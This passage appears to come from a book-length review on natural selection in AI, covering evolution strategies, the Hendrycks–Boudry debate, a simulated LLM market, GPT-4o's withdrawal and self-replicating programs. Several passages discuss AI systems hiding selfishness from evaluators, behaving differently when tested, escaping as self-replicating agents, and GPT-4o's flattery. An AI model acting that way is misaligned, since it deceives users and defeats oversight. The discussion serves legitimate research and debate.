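In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made many altered copies of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made each copy by adding a small random number to every weight, then tested it. Almost every change harmed the smallest models, but the share of changes that improved a model's score on reasoning tasks rose steadily with model size.

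Most of the improved copies were specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 altered copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Training hadn't already found these changes because a base model is a compromise between many tasks, and many models with similar weights do one task better and the rest worse.

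A toy experiment shows when this happens. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves and then altered them at random, looking for copies that could continue a straight line:

- Without training, small random changes had almost no effect on what the network drew, and good solutions were far away.
- After training on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different kinds of continuation, and some fitted the line well.
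- After training only on straight lines, the network was already nearly perfect, and no change could improve it.

The last case is the one that Kruijssen's theorem covers, and the middle one is closer to a large language model.

To test how useful these chance improvements are, Gan and Isola generated up to 5,000 random variants of a model, kept the best 50, and chose each answer by a vote among their outputs. On models with up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard reward-based training methods that used the same amount of computation. But running 50 models for every answer takes a lot of computation, and part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The procedure is a sieve in de Vries's sense, because it selects good variants once and builds nothing further on them.

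*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a follow-up, tested 300 random changes to each model's weights at each noise level. It found copies that were better at school mathematics problems for 12 of 18 models, but no improved copies of any model for the three behaviours that only a narrow range of weights can produce. Random mutation can improve a large network when many good solutions lie close to its current weights, which depends on the behaviour as well as the network.

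### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies use random changes repeatedly. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to all the weights of language models:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
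4. Multiply each copy's noise by its rescaled score, average the results, and add a small multiple of this average to the original weights.
5. Discard the copies and start again from the new weights.

The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent. GRPO, the method of training by reward described earlier, raised average accuracy by about 21 points. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights, so it was a surprise that a population of 30 worked on these larger models.

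Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies and the same population size but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by only a few points. The two studies share two models on Countdown:

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
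|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's results differed much more between the two studies than those of evolution strategies, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from how well each group ran GRPO. Both studies found that random changes to all the weights, with a population of only 30, can improve a language model.

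As Abdi and colleagues kept training a model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 10 per cent from its best level. Under GRPO it stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. They shifted nearly all the weights, while GRPO left about 95 per cent practically untouched. The random noise keeps changing weights that are irrelevant to Countdown, and the training score doesn't reflect the damage. Animals that live in dark caves lose their sight in a similar way, partly because selection no longer removes the mutations that spoil their eyes. One test can't show how general the loss is, but it suggests that random variation is a poor way to pass on abilities that nobody is testing.

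The population size that evolution strategies need depends on the model the search starts from. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved capable models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with a population of two, after turning off the rescaling of scores. With two copies, rescaling turns any difference in scores into +1 and −1, whether the copies solved 51 and 50 problems or 90 and 10, so luck counts as much as real superiority. They don't claim that two copies are always enough.

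Starting from an untrained network is much harder. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights with populations of 2 to 1,048,576 copies. The smallest population did far worse than the large ones. The largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar size trained by gradient descent, but took about 180 times as much computing time. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution strategies are the better method. The advantage of large populations fits Gan and Isola's finding that improvements are rare around untrained weights and common around the weights of large trained models.

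Sarkar and colleagues also proved a limit on noise that resembles the error threshold. As with the random mutations described earlier, if the noise per weight stays the same, the distance that a copy moves grows with the square root of the number of weights. For the average update to follow the true slope in ever larger networks, the noise per weight must shrink faster than this distance grows. A network with 100 times as many weights needs noise less than about a tenth as strong. If the noise shrinks too slowly, the updates can grow without limit for some tasks. However, Gan and Isola used equally strong noise on all their models, and the larger ones tolerated it better. Large trained models may therefore be more robust than the theorem's worst case.

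The robustness may come partly from the method. Evolution strategies raise the average score of many altered copies of a model, which favours weights that still score well after small changes, as in survival of the flattest. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for brief answers, training with GRPO sometimes led it to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless they also penalised it for straying from the original model. Training with evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty. They hypothesise that averaging over altered copies makes such cheating harder, because it usually depends on exact weights and fails in most of the copies. They tested only one model on one task.

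Evolution strategies are only partly like natural selection. The 30 copies vary and differ in their scores, but none has offspring of its own. The next 30 all descend from one set of weights, to which every copy contributed, including the worst, whose noise is applied in reverse. The population is used to estimate the slope, and Sarkar and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true slope when the noise is small enough. Evolution strategies show that random variation can improve a large network without competing lineages.

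### How inherited learning removes the wait

Fine-tuning by gradient descent doesn't require trying random changes, and every later copy inherits the result. Lo and Zhao used the mathematical model introduced in the first section to calculate how much time inherited learning can save. Their model fits a plant that lives where 60 per cent of years are wet and 40 per cent are dry, in no predictable order. Each seed suits either wet or dry years. Seeds that suit the year they get all leave the same number of offspring, and the rest die. A lineage's behaviour, f, is the share of its seeds that suit wet years.

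The best behaviour in the long run is 0.6, the same as the probability of a wet year. A lineage with only wet-year seeds would do well for a while and then die out in the first dry year. If p is the probability of a wet year, the growth that a lineage loses per generation, compared with the best behaviour, is:

loss = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The loss, measured on a logarithmic scale, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. For a lineage with f = 0.5, the loss is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020, so the lineage grows about 2 per cent more slowly per generation than one with the best behaviour.

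Suppose wet and dry years used to be equally common, so that nearly all the plants have f = 0.5 and only one in a million has f = 0.6. For the two kinds to become equally common, their ratio has to change by a factor of a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and the ratio's logarithm rises by 0.020 per generation on average, so selection alone needs roughly 690 generations. Chance variation in the weather can easily shift this by a few hundred generations either way. For most of that time the population hardly changes, because the better plants are too rare to affect the average. If no plant has f = 0.6 at the start, none ever will, because Lo and Zhao leave mutation out of the model.

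Now suppose the plants can learn. In each generation, the lineage with f = 0.5 closes a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring inherit the improvement. Its behaviour goes from 0.5 to 0.51, then to 0.519. After 22 generations, the growth loss has fallen to about 1 per cent of its original value. This would happen even if no plant had started with the best behaviour, because the whole population improves at once.

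Learning also prevents most of the change that selection could have caused. As the common lineage catches up, the rare one loses its advantage. In this example, the rare lineage becomes only about 11 per cent more common, on average, before the two are practically the same. A population that learns quickly can therefore adapt with very little natural selection, even if its members vary and reproduce.

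Lo and Zhao then add directed variation, with an evaluator that picks the best variant in each generation before learning continues. Self-modifying coding agents work in a broadly similar way. In Lo and Zhao's own example, the probability changes from 0.4 to 0.6 and one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. They counted the generations until the growth loss fell to 1 per cent of its starting value:

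| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, with one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Even one variant helps because the model assumes that every variant moves towards the target. Random mutations would often move the wrong way, so the last two rows show the benefit of directed variation, not of variation in general. This assumption is generous, and so is the assumption that learners move in the right direction. A real training program gets its direction from an error measure or a reward that someone had to choose.

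### Faster arrival at the wrong target

The evaluator's target may be wrong. Suppose the best behaviour is still 0.6, but the evaluator prefers 0.3. The lineage starts at 0.5, where its growth loss is 0.020. If it closes a tenth of the gap to the evaluator's target in each generation, its behaviour is about 0.37 after ten generations and its true growth loss is 0.11. If it also produces one variant per generation, under the assumptions in Lo and Zhao's example, it typically reaches about 0.30 in the same time, and its loss is 0.19. The variants therefore improve the lineage more by the evaluator's measure but increase its true growth loss.

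In the model, selection can eventually correct the mistake, because it depends on how many offspring the plants actually have, not on the evaluator's target. A lineage that kept the behaviour 0.6 would outgrow the one that learned the wrong target. Starting from one in a million, it would take about 70 generations to become as common. If the evaluator's target were 0.55, the lineage that learned it would lose much less growth, and the correct lineage would need about 2,700 generations to match it. Smaller errors in the target therefore do less harm per generation but last far longer. Selection cannot correct the mistake if every lineage has learned from the same evaluator, because no individuals with the right behaviour remain.

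## Whether choice by developers and customers counts as natural selection

Developers decide which models to train, release and withdraw, and customers decide which ones to use. Their decisions make some models common and others rare. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this process is likely to meet Lewontin's conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. He then inferred that competition will favour selfish AI systems. The three conditions are necessary for that inference but not sufficient.

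### Many kinds of agent, unequally copied

Hendrycks expects many different AI agents rather than one dominant system. Several agents can work in parallel, and armies, companies and private users all want agents suited to their own purposes. A varied group also tends to make better decisions than a single expert. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. Three copies of one model would mostly make the same mistakes, so this benefit requires different agents.

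These reasons for wanting variety don't guarantee it, since customers who all preferred the same assistant would reduce it. But the condition of variety is easy to meet, because Hugging Face alone holds well over a million models, and even agents with identical weights can have different prompts.

Hendrycks points to markets as an example of differential fitness. When a product sells well, its maker keeps improving it and rivals imitate it, as other companies imitated TikTok's short videos. An AI system could spread in the same way because it is useful or only appears to be.

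One of his examples is the web browser. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had a near monopoly, partly because users could not remove it, but it worked badly with newer websites and people moved to Google's Chrome. In 2022 Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in favour of its newer browser, Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The code reproduced in this case, rather than the companies, since Microsoft still exists but its browser now descends largely from a competitor's code.

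AI models differ in how many descendants they have, as the family trees on Hugging Face show, but it is less clear which of their traits cause these differences.

### Whether imitation is enough for heredity

Retention is the weakest part of the argument, because Hendrycks requires only that earlier generations influence each new one "in any way". He counts the condition as met if developers copy an earlier model, adjust it, train a new one on its output, reuse its data or design, or imitate what it does.

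He supports this with the Price equation, which he says requires similarity between successive versions but not copying. The equation doesn't require similarity either. It holds even if descendants are nothing like their ancestors, in which case the inheritance term cancels the effect of selection. So the equation can't show that a slight resemblance is enough.

Heredity also requires descendants to resemble their own ancestors more than they resemble the rest of the earlier generation. Suppose five companies train new models on the same web pages, which contain text from all the earlier chatbots. The old chatbots influence every new model, but no new model resembles one of them in particular. If four of the companies instead copy the friendly tone of the fifth company's popular chatbot, their new models resemble that chatbot, and its tone has spread because the chatbot was popular.

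Cumulative selection needs more than this, because each generation has to keep most of what earlier ones gained. Suppose a model that developers train from scratch on the usual data scores 0 for some trait. In every generation, people build on models that score 10 points above the average, and the new models keep a fixed share of their predecessors' score:

| Share kept | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 10 | Upper limit |
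|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 58.6 | 90 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 100 | None |

At 20 per cent there is retention in Hendrycks's sense, but progress stops almost at once. Weak heritability is less of a problem in animals, because the offspring of exceptional parents usually fall back only towards the population's current average, which earlier selection has already moved. Training from scratch pulls every generation back to the same starting point, although that point can move if a growing share of the data is text that earlier models wrote.

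Imitation is also an unreliable way to copy anything complicated. If a product depends on 20 design choices, and a rival who sees only the finished product has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly, the rival will get all 20 right about 12 per cent of the time. By Eigen's formula, the original design would have to leave more than eight times as many copies as the flawed imitations to persist. Technology still accumulates improvements because engineers test their imitations and fix the faults. Much of the accumulation then comes from the engineers' understanding, and less from selection among the imitations.

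Rivals can imitate only the traits they can observe, such as a friendly tone. A disposition that rarely appears in behavior would have to be passed on through the weights or through training on a model's output. Hendrycks worries mainly about dispositions such as a drive for power, which a system may have reason to hide, so imitation supports his argument less well for these than for visible traits. Fine-tuning an existing model is a much stronger form of retention, so his case is more convincing for lineages that share weights.

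### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are only a minimum. Using Godfrey-Smith's scales, they argue that AI evolution is far from a paradigm case of natural selection. Improvements pass freely between competing lineages, so the family tree becomes tangled. Engineers can also replace a large part of a design at once, whereas species mostly evolve in small steps.

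Boudry and Friederich emphasize foresight most. People who understand a technology can choose which variants to produce and which to keep, and choosing which to keep affects the result more. For example, a breeder who keeps only gentle dogs will end up with gentle dogs even if mutations are random.

They therefore compare AI systems to domesticated animals, using a common biological test of domestication, whether people control reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, since most roam freely and choose their own mates. AI systems meet the test more clearly. OpenAI decided to build a successor to GPT-4 and then decided to release it as GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

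In an appendix, Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, and they consider the choice of name a verbal matter. But they accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. They say he shows that AI development meets a definition broad enough to include dog breeding, then predicts its results by analogy with wild animals. Dog breeders have often selected against the traits Hendrycks expects in AI, by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from mating.

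Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

Their slogan that more foresight makes a process less Darwinian combines two effects, which the Price equation separates. Suppose developers want politer models. If they fine-tune every model to be more polite, the average rises through the inheritance term, and selection contributes nothing. If they keep the polite models and delete the rude ones, the whole rise comes from the covariance between politeness and survival, however carefully they planned it. Foresight in producing variants means that less of the change comes from selection. Inherited learning has a similar effect in Lo and Zhao's model, where a population that learns needn't wait for rare, better-adapted individuals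 to multiply. Foresight about which variants to keep changes which traits are selected, without reducing the amount of selection.

### Markets without a plan

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people favour the animals they like and change the breed without intending to. Few customers practise methodical selection, and people who subscribe to the chatbot they enjoy most are closer to practising unconscious selection. Boudry and Friederich recognise that a market can produce outcomes that none of its participants wanted.

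Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced such an outcome on a small scale in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, it had to solve an arithmetic problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and it earned 100 units for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a prompt that the model had rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents were not told the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory.

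One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged one unit per token, the small pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. A third group had no payments, and two agents chosen at random were replaced in every round. The averages over ten runs of each kind were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
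|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

A control is necessary because the rewriting itself may have tended to produce more careful prompts. The figure also rose in the random group, though that rise could be chance. We therefore cannot attribute all of the increase from 37 to 94 per cent to selection. The fall to 10 per cent went against any such tendency. By the end, prompts in the second market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", and in eight of the ten runs all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

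Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right. There was no penalty for inaccuracy, so selecting for brevity also selected against accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues call these correlated traits. The same thing happens in animal breeding. People bred flat-faced dogs for their looks, and these dogs have trouble breathing.

The population passes the tests of variation, reproduction, heredity and cause, and no one judged the agents individually. But selection remained under human control, because the researchers wrote the payment rules and the program that replaced bankrupt agents. Pilgrim and colleagues liken the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. Real customers would also soon abandon a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, although they might not notice a similar decline in work that is hard to check. The experiment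 supports the narrower claim that people can control reproduction completely and still get a trait they did not want.

### The exchange over human control

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, uses the term for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

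Boudry responded that July with a commentary in PNAS, condensed from a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The essay treats the breeder and ecosystem scenarios as equivalent to domestication and going feral, and reviews the evidence for each. In the breeder scenario, developers already improve prompts and whole models through repeated rounds of variation and selection. The main example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulated world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time.

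Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought some current methods were "edging closer" to an ecosystem. They cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own software to produce new versions of themselves. Boudry replied that an agent's chance of having offspring depends mostly on its score on two sets of programming tasks, which people chose. The evidence favours him on this point, because the agents produced the variants but did not set the criterion for keeping them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes the same division in its model, where people control fitness by allocating computing resources and the programs determine what their descendants are like.

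The April paper also objected to the comparison with domestication. People bred cattle for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and these traits have little effect on how easy cattle and maize are to control. People will select AI for cognitive ability, which has allowed humans to control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. That shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate, but a chess program can only play chess. An agent that can find and repair weaknesses in software can also exploit them, whether or not it wishes to dominate.

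Another objection was that nobody controls the breeding. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, companies and criminals can all copy and modify the model. A company may select for obedience while a website operator using the model selects for whatever keeps people online. Müller and his co-authors thought this looked more like ecology than animal breeding.

Boudry points out that domestication has nearly always happened without central direction. Thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the crops of medieval Europe. He adds that many breeders with different aims should produce many kinds of AI, just as they produced many kinds of dog. If some select for addictiveness or criminal uses, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs a cigarette.

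This reply works well where the selectors want different things, but less well where they face the same pressure. Nearly everyone who runs a language model pays for computing, for example, so the simulated market's charge per token has a counterpart in almost every real market. Many independent selectors can therefore push their lineages in the same direction without agreeing to, or even noticing.

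### What breeders can see

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that breeding can go wrong even if people keep control of it. They wrote that as AI systems become more complex, evaluation "will inevitably be 'phenotypic'", meaning that people can judge only outward behaviour. Behavioural tests are bad at finding rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. If customers hold 100 million conversations a day with the model, the failure will happen about 1,000 times a day.

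Boudry accepts that people will probably be able to judge AI systems only by their surface features, and that this carries some risk. But he says dog breeders domesticated dogs over thousands of years by choosing them for appearance and behaviour, without knowing anything about genes or embryos.

The comparison with dog breeding shows that selection can work without an understanding of the underlying mechanisms, but it is less reassuring about rare failures. A breeder who overlooks a dangerous temperament has a few dangerous dogs, and the next litter will vary, whereas a developer who overlooks a flaw in a model may put it into millions of identical instances on the same day. A sufficiently capable AI system might also behave better because it recognises a test, which dogs don't do.

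The April paper made a similar point about deception, which could prevent people from telling which systems are safe. Boudry and Friederich had already considered an AI that works out its breeders' criteria and hides its selfishness from them. They argued that such a system must already be selfish, so the scenario can't explain how selection made it selfish. They are right about the origin of selfishness, but if training accidentally produced even a weak selfish tendency, selection based on outward behaviour could fail to remove it. Boudry thinks selection currently works against deception, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

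None of this shows that AI evolution has escaped human control, because a company can still decide exactly which models have descendants. The argument about outward behaviour concerns control over what those descendants inherit, which the company may know little about.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is the best-known example of a model that users fought to keep. Many liked its warm and flattering manner, which OpenAI had helped to produce. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update within days because the model had begun to praise almost anything. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to this.

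On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested at once, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface at that point. More protests followed, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

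GPT-4o's manner very probably kept it in use for longer, since OpenAI would have had little reason to restore it if users had been indifferent. But OpenAI also restored GPT-4.1, which had no comparable following, and retired it from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 benefited from a trait it didn't have, much as a dark moth does when it survives because a pale one has distracted the bird.

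Six more months of service kept GPT-4o running but didn't reproduce it. OpenAI never published the model's weights, so users who liked it couldn't save a copy or build on one. OpenAI did make later models warmer, and said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company doesn't publish a full account of how its models descend from one another, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the resemblance came from shared weights or data. As OpenAI described it, staff learned what users missed and trained new models to provide it. This is directed variation in response to demand, whereas natural selection would have required warm models to leave more descendants than cold ones.

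Users and OpenAI both took part in the selection. Users created the pressure, and the company decided first to restore GPT-4o and then to retire it. The April paper raised the question of who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug, and the same question applies to GPT-4o. Boudry and Friederich's example of the cocker spaniel offers an answer. People's liking for floppy ears is enough to explain why the breed spread, without adding that spaniel genes manipulate people by producing such ears. Likewise, users' attachment is enough to explain the campaign for GPT-4o, without supposing that the model was trying to survive. The attachment did limit OpenAI's freedom for a while, and a model that people could download would have been much harder to retire.

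### Definition, control and forecast

The disagreement over definition is small. Hendrycks and his critics all accept that breeding can meet Lewontin's conditions, and Godfrey-Smith's definition also includes breeding. If developers copy or fine-tune some models more than others because of traits that the copies inherit, that is natural selection in the minimal sense. Calling it domestication specifies who controls the process, but the process still counts as natural selection in that sense.

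How much control people have is harder to settle, partly because the two scenarios are ends of a scale. A company that keeps its weights secret can stop a lineage, but the publisher of a model that others have downloaded cannot. Szathmáry and his colleagues on the April paper want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", according to his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That is hard to reconcile with publishing weights for anyone to copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as testing the model for bias or deception.

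The sharpest dispute is over the forecast. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible, without waiting for certainty. Boudry thinks such precaution ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He gives the example of countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. His objection is weaker against a narrow rule than against a general restriction on AI, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

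Boudry considers it plausible that such agents will eventually escape, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently, and he notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The virus comparison assumes that defenders can keep up with the escaped agents. The parasite comparison is strongest while AI systems depend on people to run the machines, because a parasite that destroys a host it needs usually dies too.

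## Experiments in which programs and networks evolved

Several research groups have built populations in software that meet the conditions for natural selection. The earliest contained only short programs, and later ones included neural networks and agents that run on language models. In some, whatever copied itself best became common, while in others researchers chose a score and let the best scorers reproduce.

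### Programs that copy themselves

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds many small programs. Ray wrote the first one by hand. It only copied itself, and random errors altered some of the copies. Programs that got more memory and processor time than their neighbours left more copies, without anyone scoring them. Parasites evolved that lacked working instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. A parasite can be shorter than its host and so quicker to copy, but it can't reproduce where hosts are scarce. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that symbiosis also evolved in Tierra.

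A similar system called Avida gives programs extra running time for doing calculations, so researchers set part of the selection criterion. Some Avida programs have evolved to behave differently when they are being tested.

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without one. They generated 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters, in a language with only ten instructions. Most characters therefore did nothing. The computer then repeated three steps:

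1. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
2. Run the result for a limited time. The instructions can copy characters from one place to another, so the pair can rewrite itself as it runs.
3. Cut the result in half and return both halves to the collection, which the researchers call a soup.

A program replicates in this soup by overwriting its partner with a copy of itself, so the number of programs never changes. The programs had no task and received no score, yet self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. In one run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced character by character, the first replicator appeared in round 2,355 but couldn't tolerate zeros in the soup, and a different family of replicators eventually replaced it.

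A replicator could also die out by chance, through drift. When the researchers added one working replicator to a random soup, it or another replicator took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. About half the time, a lone replicator is the second program in its pair, and the first program may destroy it before it can copy itself.

Replicators didn't arise in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write took up 60 of the 64 characters. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed a 25-character replicator. Replicators took over when the researchers planted them in either language, but none appeared in random soups after billions of program runs. Selection can't begin until a replicator has arisen by chance, which is much less likely if the shortest possible one is long.

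Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because the programs modified themselves and each other, not because of random starting conditions or mutations. They could detect a replicator only after it had taken over, however. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, who include two of the original researchers, developed a direct test. They run a program next to random characters, run the resulting copy next to new random characters, and continue for five generations to see whether the program survives. With this test, they counted how many programs each method had to examine before it produced the first replicator:

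| Method | Programs examined, on average |
|---|---|
| Programs that run in pairs, as in the original experiment | 5 million |
| New random programs, all characters equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, about half of the characters being instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful character made common | 94,000 |

So random search can find replicators faster than interaction between programs, but only with help from researchers who know which characters are useful. When all characters were equally likely, interaction was about six times faster. A replicator still needs interaction to spread, because a program that never interacts with another has nothing to overwrite. The 2026 results weaken the claim about how replicators first arise, but not the evidence that selection began once they existed.

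### Networks that copy their own genotype

Boaz Shvartzman and Yoav Ram of Tel Aviv University gave the most direct demonstration of evolution in neural networks. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024), they bred a population of 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. They call each one a SeRANN, short for self-replicating artificial neural network. In most experiments with evolving networks, a separate program copies the networks and adds mutations at a rate the researcher chooses. A SeRANN copies itself, and the mutations are the errors it makes in copying.

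Each SeRANN has a genotype, a string of 100 ones and zeros. The genotype encodes a short piece of code that specifies the network's layers, their sizes and some training settings. A separate network, which the researchers trained beforehand and then left unchanged, translates the genotype into code, much as a cell translates genes into proteins. The genotype does not include the weights, so every SeRANN starts with random weights and has to learn from scratch.

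Each network receives two inputs, a picture of a handwritten digit and a genotype. It has to name the digit and reproduce the genotype. One generation works as follows:

1. Gradient descent trains each network on 57,000 pictures and 57,000 artificial genotypes, going through them five times.
2. The network classifies 3,000 new pictures. The share it gets right is its fertility.
3. While classifying them, it also copies its own genotype 3,000 times, with occasional errors. These copies are its potential offspring.
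4. The computer draws the next generation at random from all the potential offspring, giving each parent a chance in proportion to its fertility.
5. The translator turns the chosen genotypes into code. If the code doesn't run, the offspring dies.

A SeRANN's fitness is its fertility times the share of its offspring that survive. A network that classifies digits well but copies its code badly will have many offspring whose code is broken.

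The code also contains a number that divides the training effort between the two tasks. In the ancestor, so much of the effort went to classification that early networks made between two and seven errors per copy on average. If errors occur independently, an average of five means that fewer than one copy in a hundred is perfect. By the last 500 generations the average was 0.04, so about 96 per cent of copies were perfect. Part of the improvement came from mutations that shifted effort towards copying. Two later mutations of this kind reduced copying errors by between 1.8 and 13 per cent and lowered fertility by less than a tenth of a per cent. No one had selected networks for low mutation rates, but networks that copied more accurately became common because more of their offspring worked.

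Shvartzman and Ram found many other effects that biologists know from microbes. Twenty-four mutations spread through the whole population, and those with larger advantages usually spread faster. Eight of them didn't change the code and probably spread because they were in the same genotypes as useful ones. Some useful mutations arose in several lineages at once, and the lineages then slowed each other's spread. Mutations also changed each other's effects. With either of two particular mutations alone, 93 to 98 per cent of offspring survived, but with both, only 47 per cent did. Lethal mutations became rarer over time, which the researchers attribute to survival of the flattest.

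In one lineage, a harmful mutation led to an improvement. Around generation 805, the mutation moved a layer from the copying task to the classification task. Fertility rose from 0.93 to 0.96, but the network made 5.5 errors per copy and only about 6 per cent of its offspring survived, so its fitness fell from roughly 0.93 to 0.06. One surviving offspring had six new mutations. Three undid the damage by restoring the ancestor's genotype at those positions, and the other three eventually spread through the whole population.

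This population passes all seven tests for natural selection. The networks vary and keep producing new variants, their offspring inherit the differences, and those differences affect how many offspring they have. They compete for a fixed number of places, and improvements accumulate. Neural networks can therefore undergo natural selection in the full sense. The reproduction of these networks was scaffolded, however, because other programs had to translate the genotypes and build and train the offspring.

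The setting was very small and artificial. The task, recognising handwritten digits, is elementary for neural networks. The researchers chose the ancestor because, in a trial, it had the most living descendants after 100 generations, and they trained the translator to tolerate small errors, which made the fitness landscape smoother. No network had more than two million weights, yet the main experiment took about 73 days on eight powerful processors. Offspring inherited only 100 bits describing how to build and train a network, so what evolved was closer to a training recipe than to a model whose weights people copy and fine-tune.

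### Copying weights from the best performers

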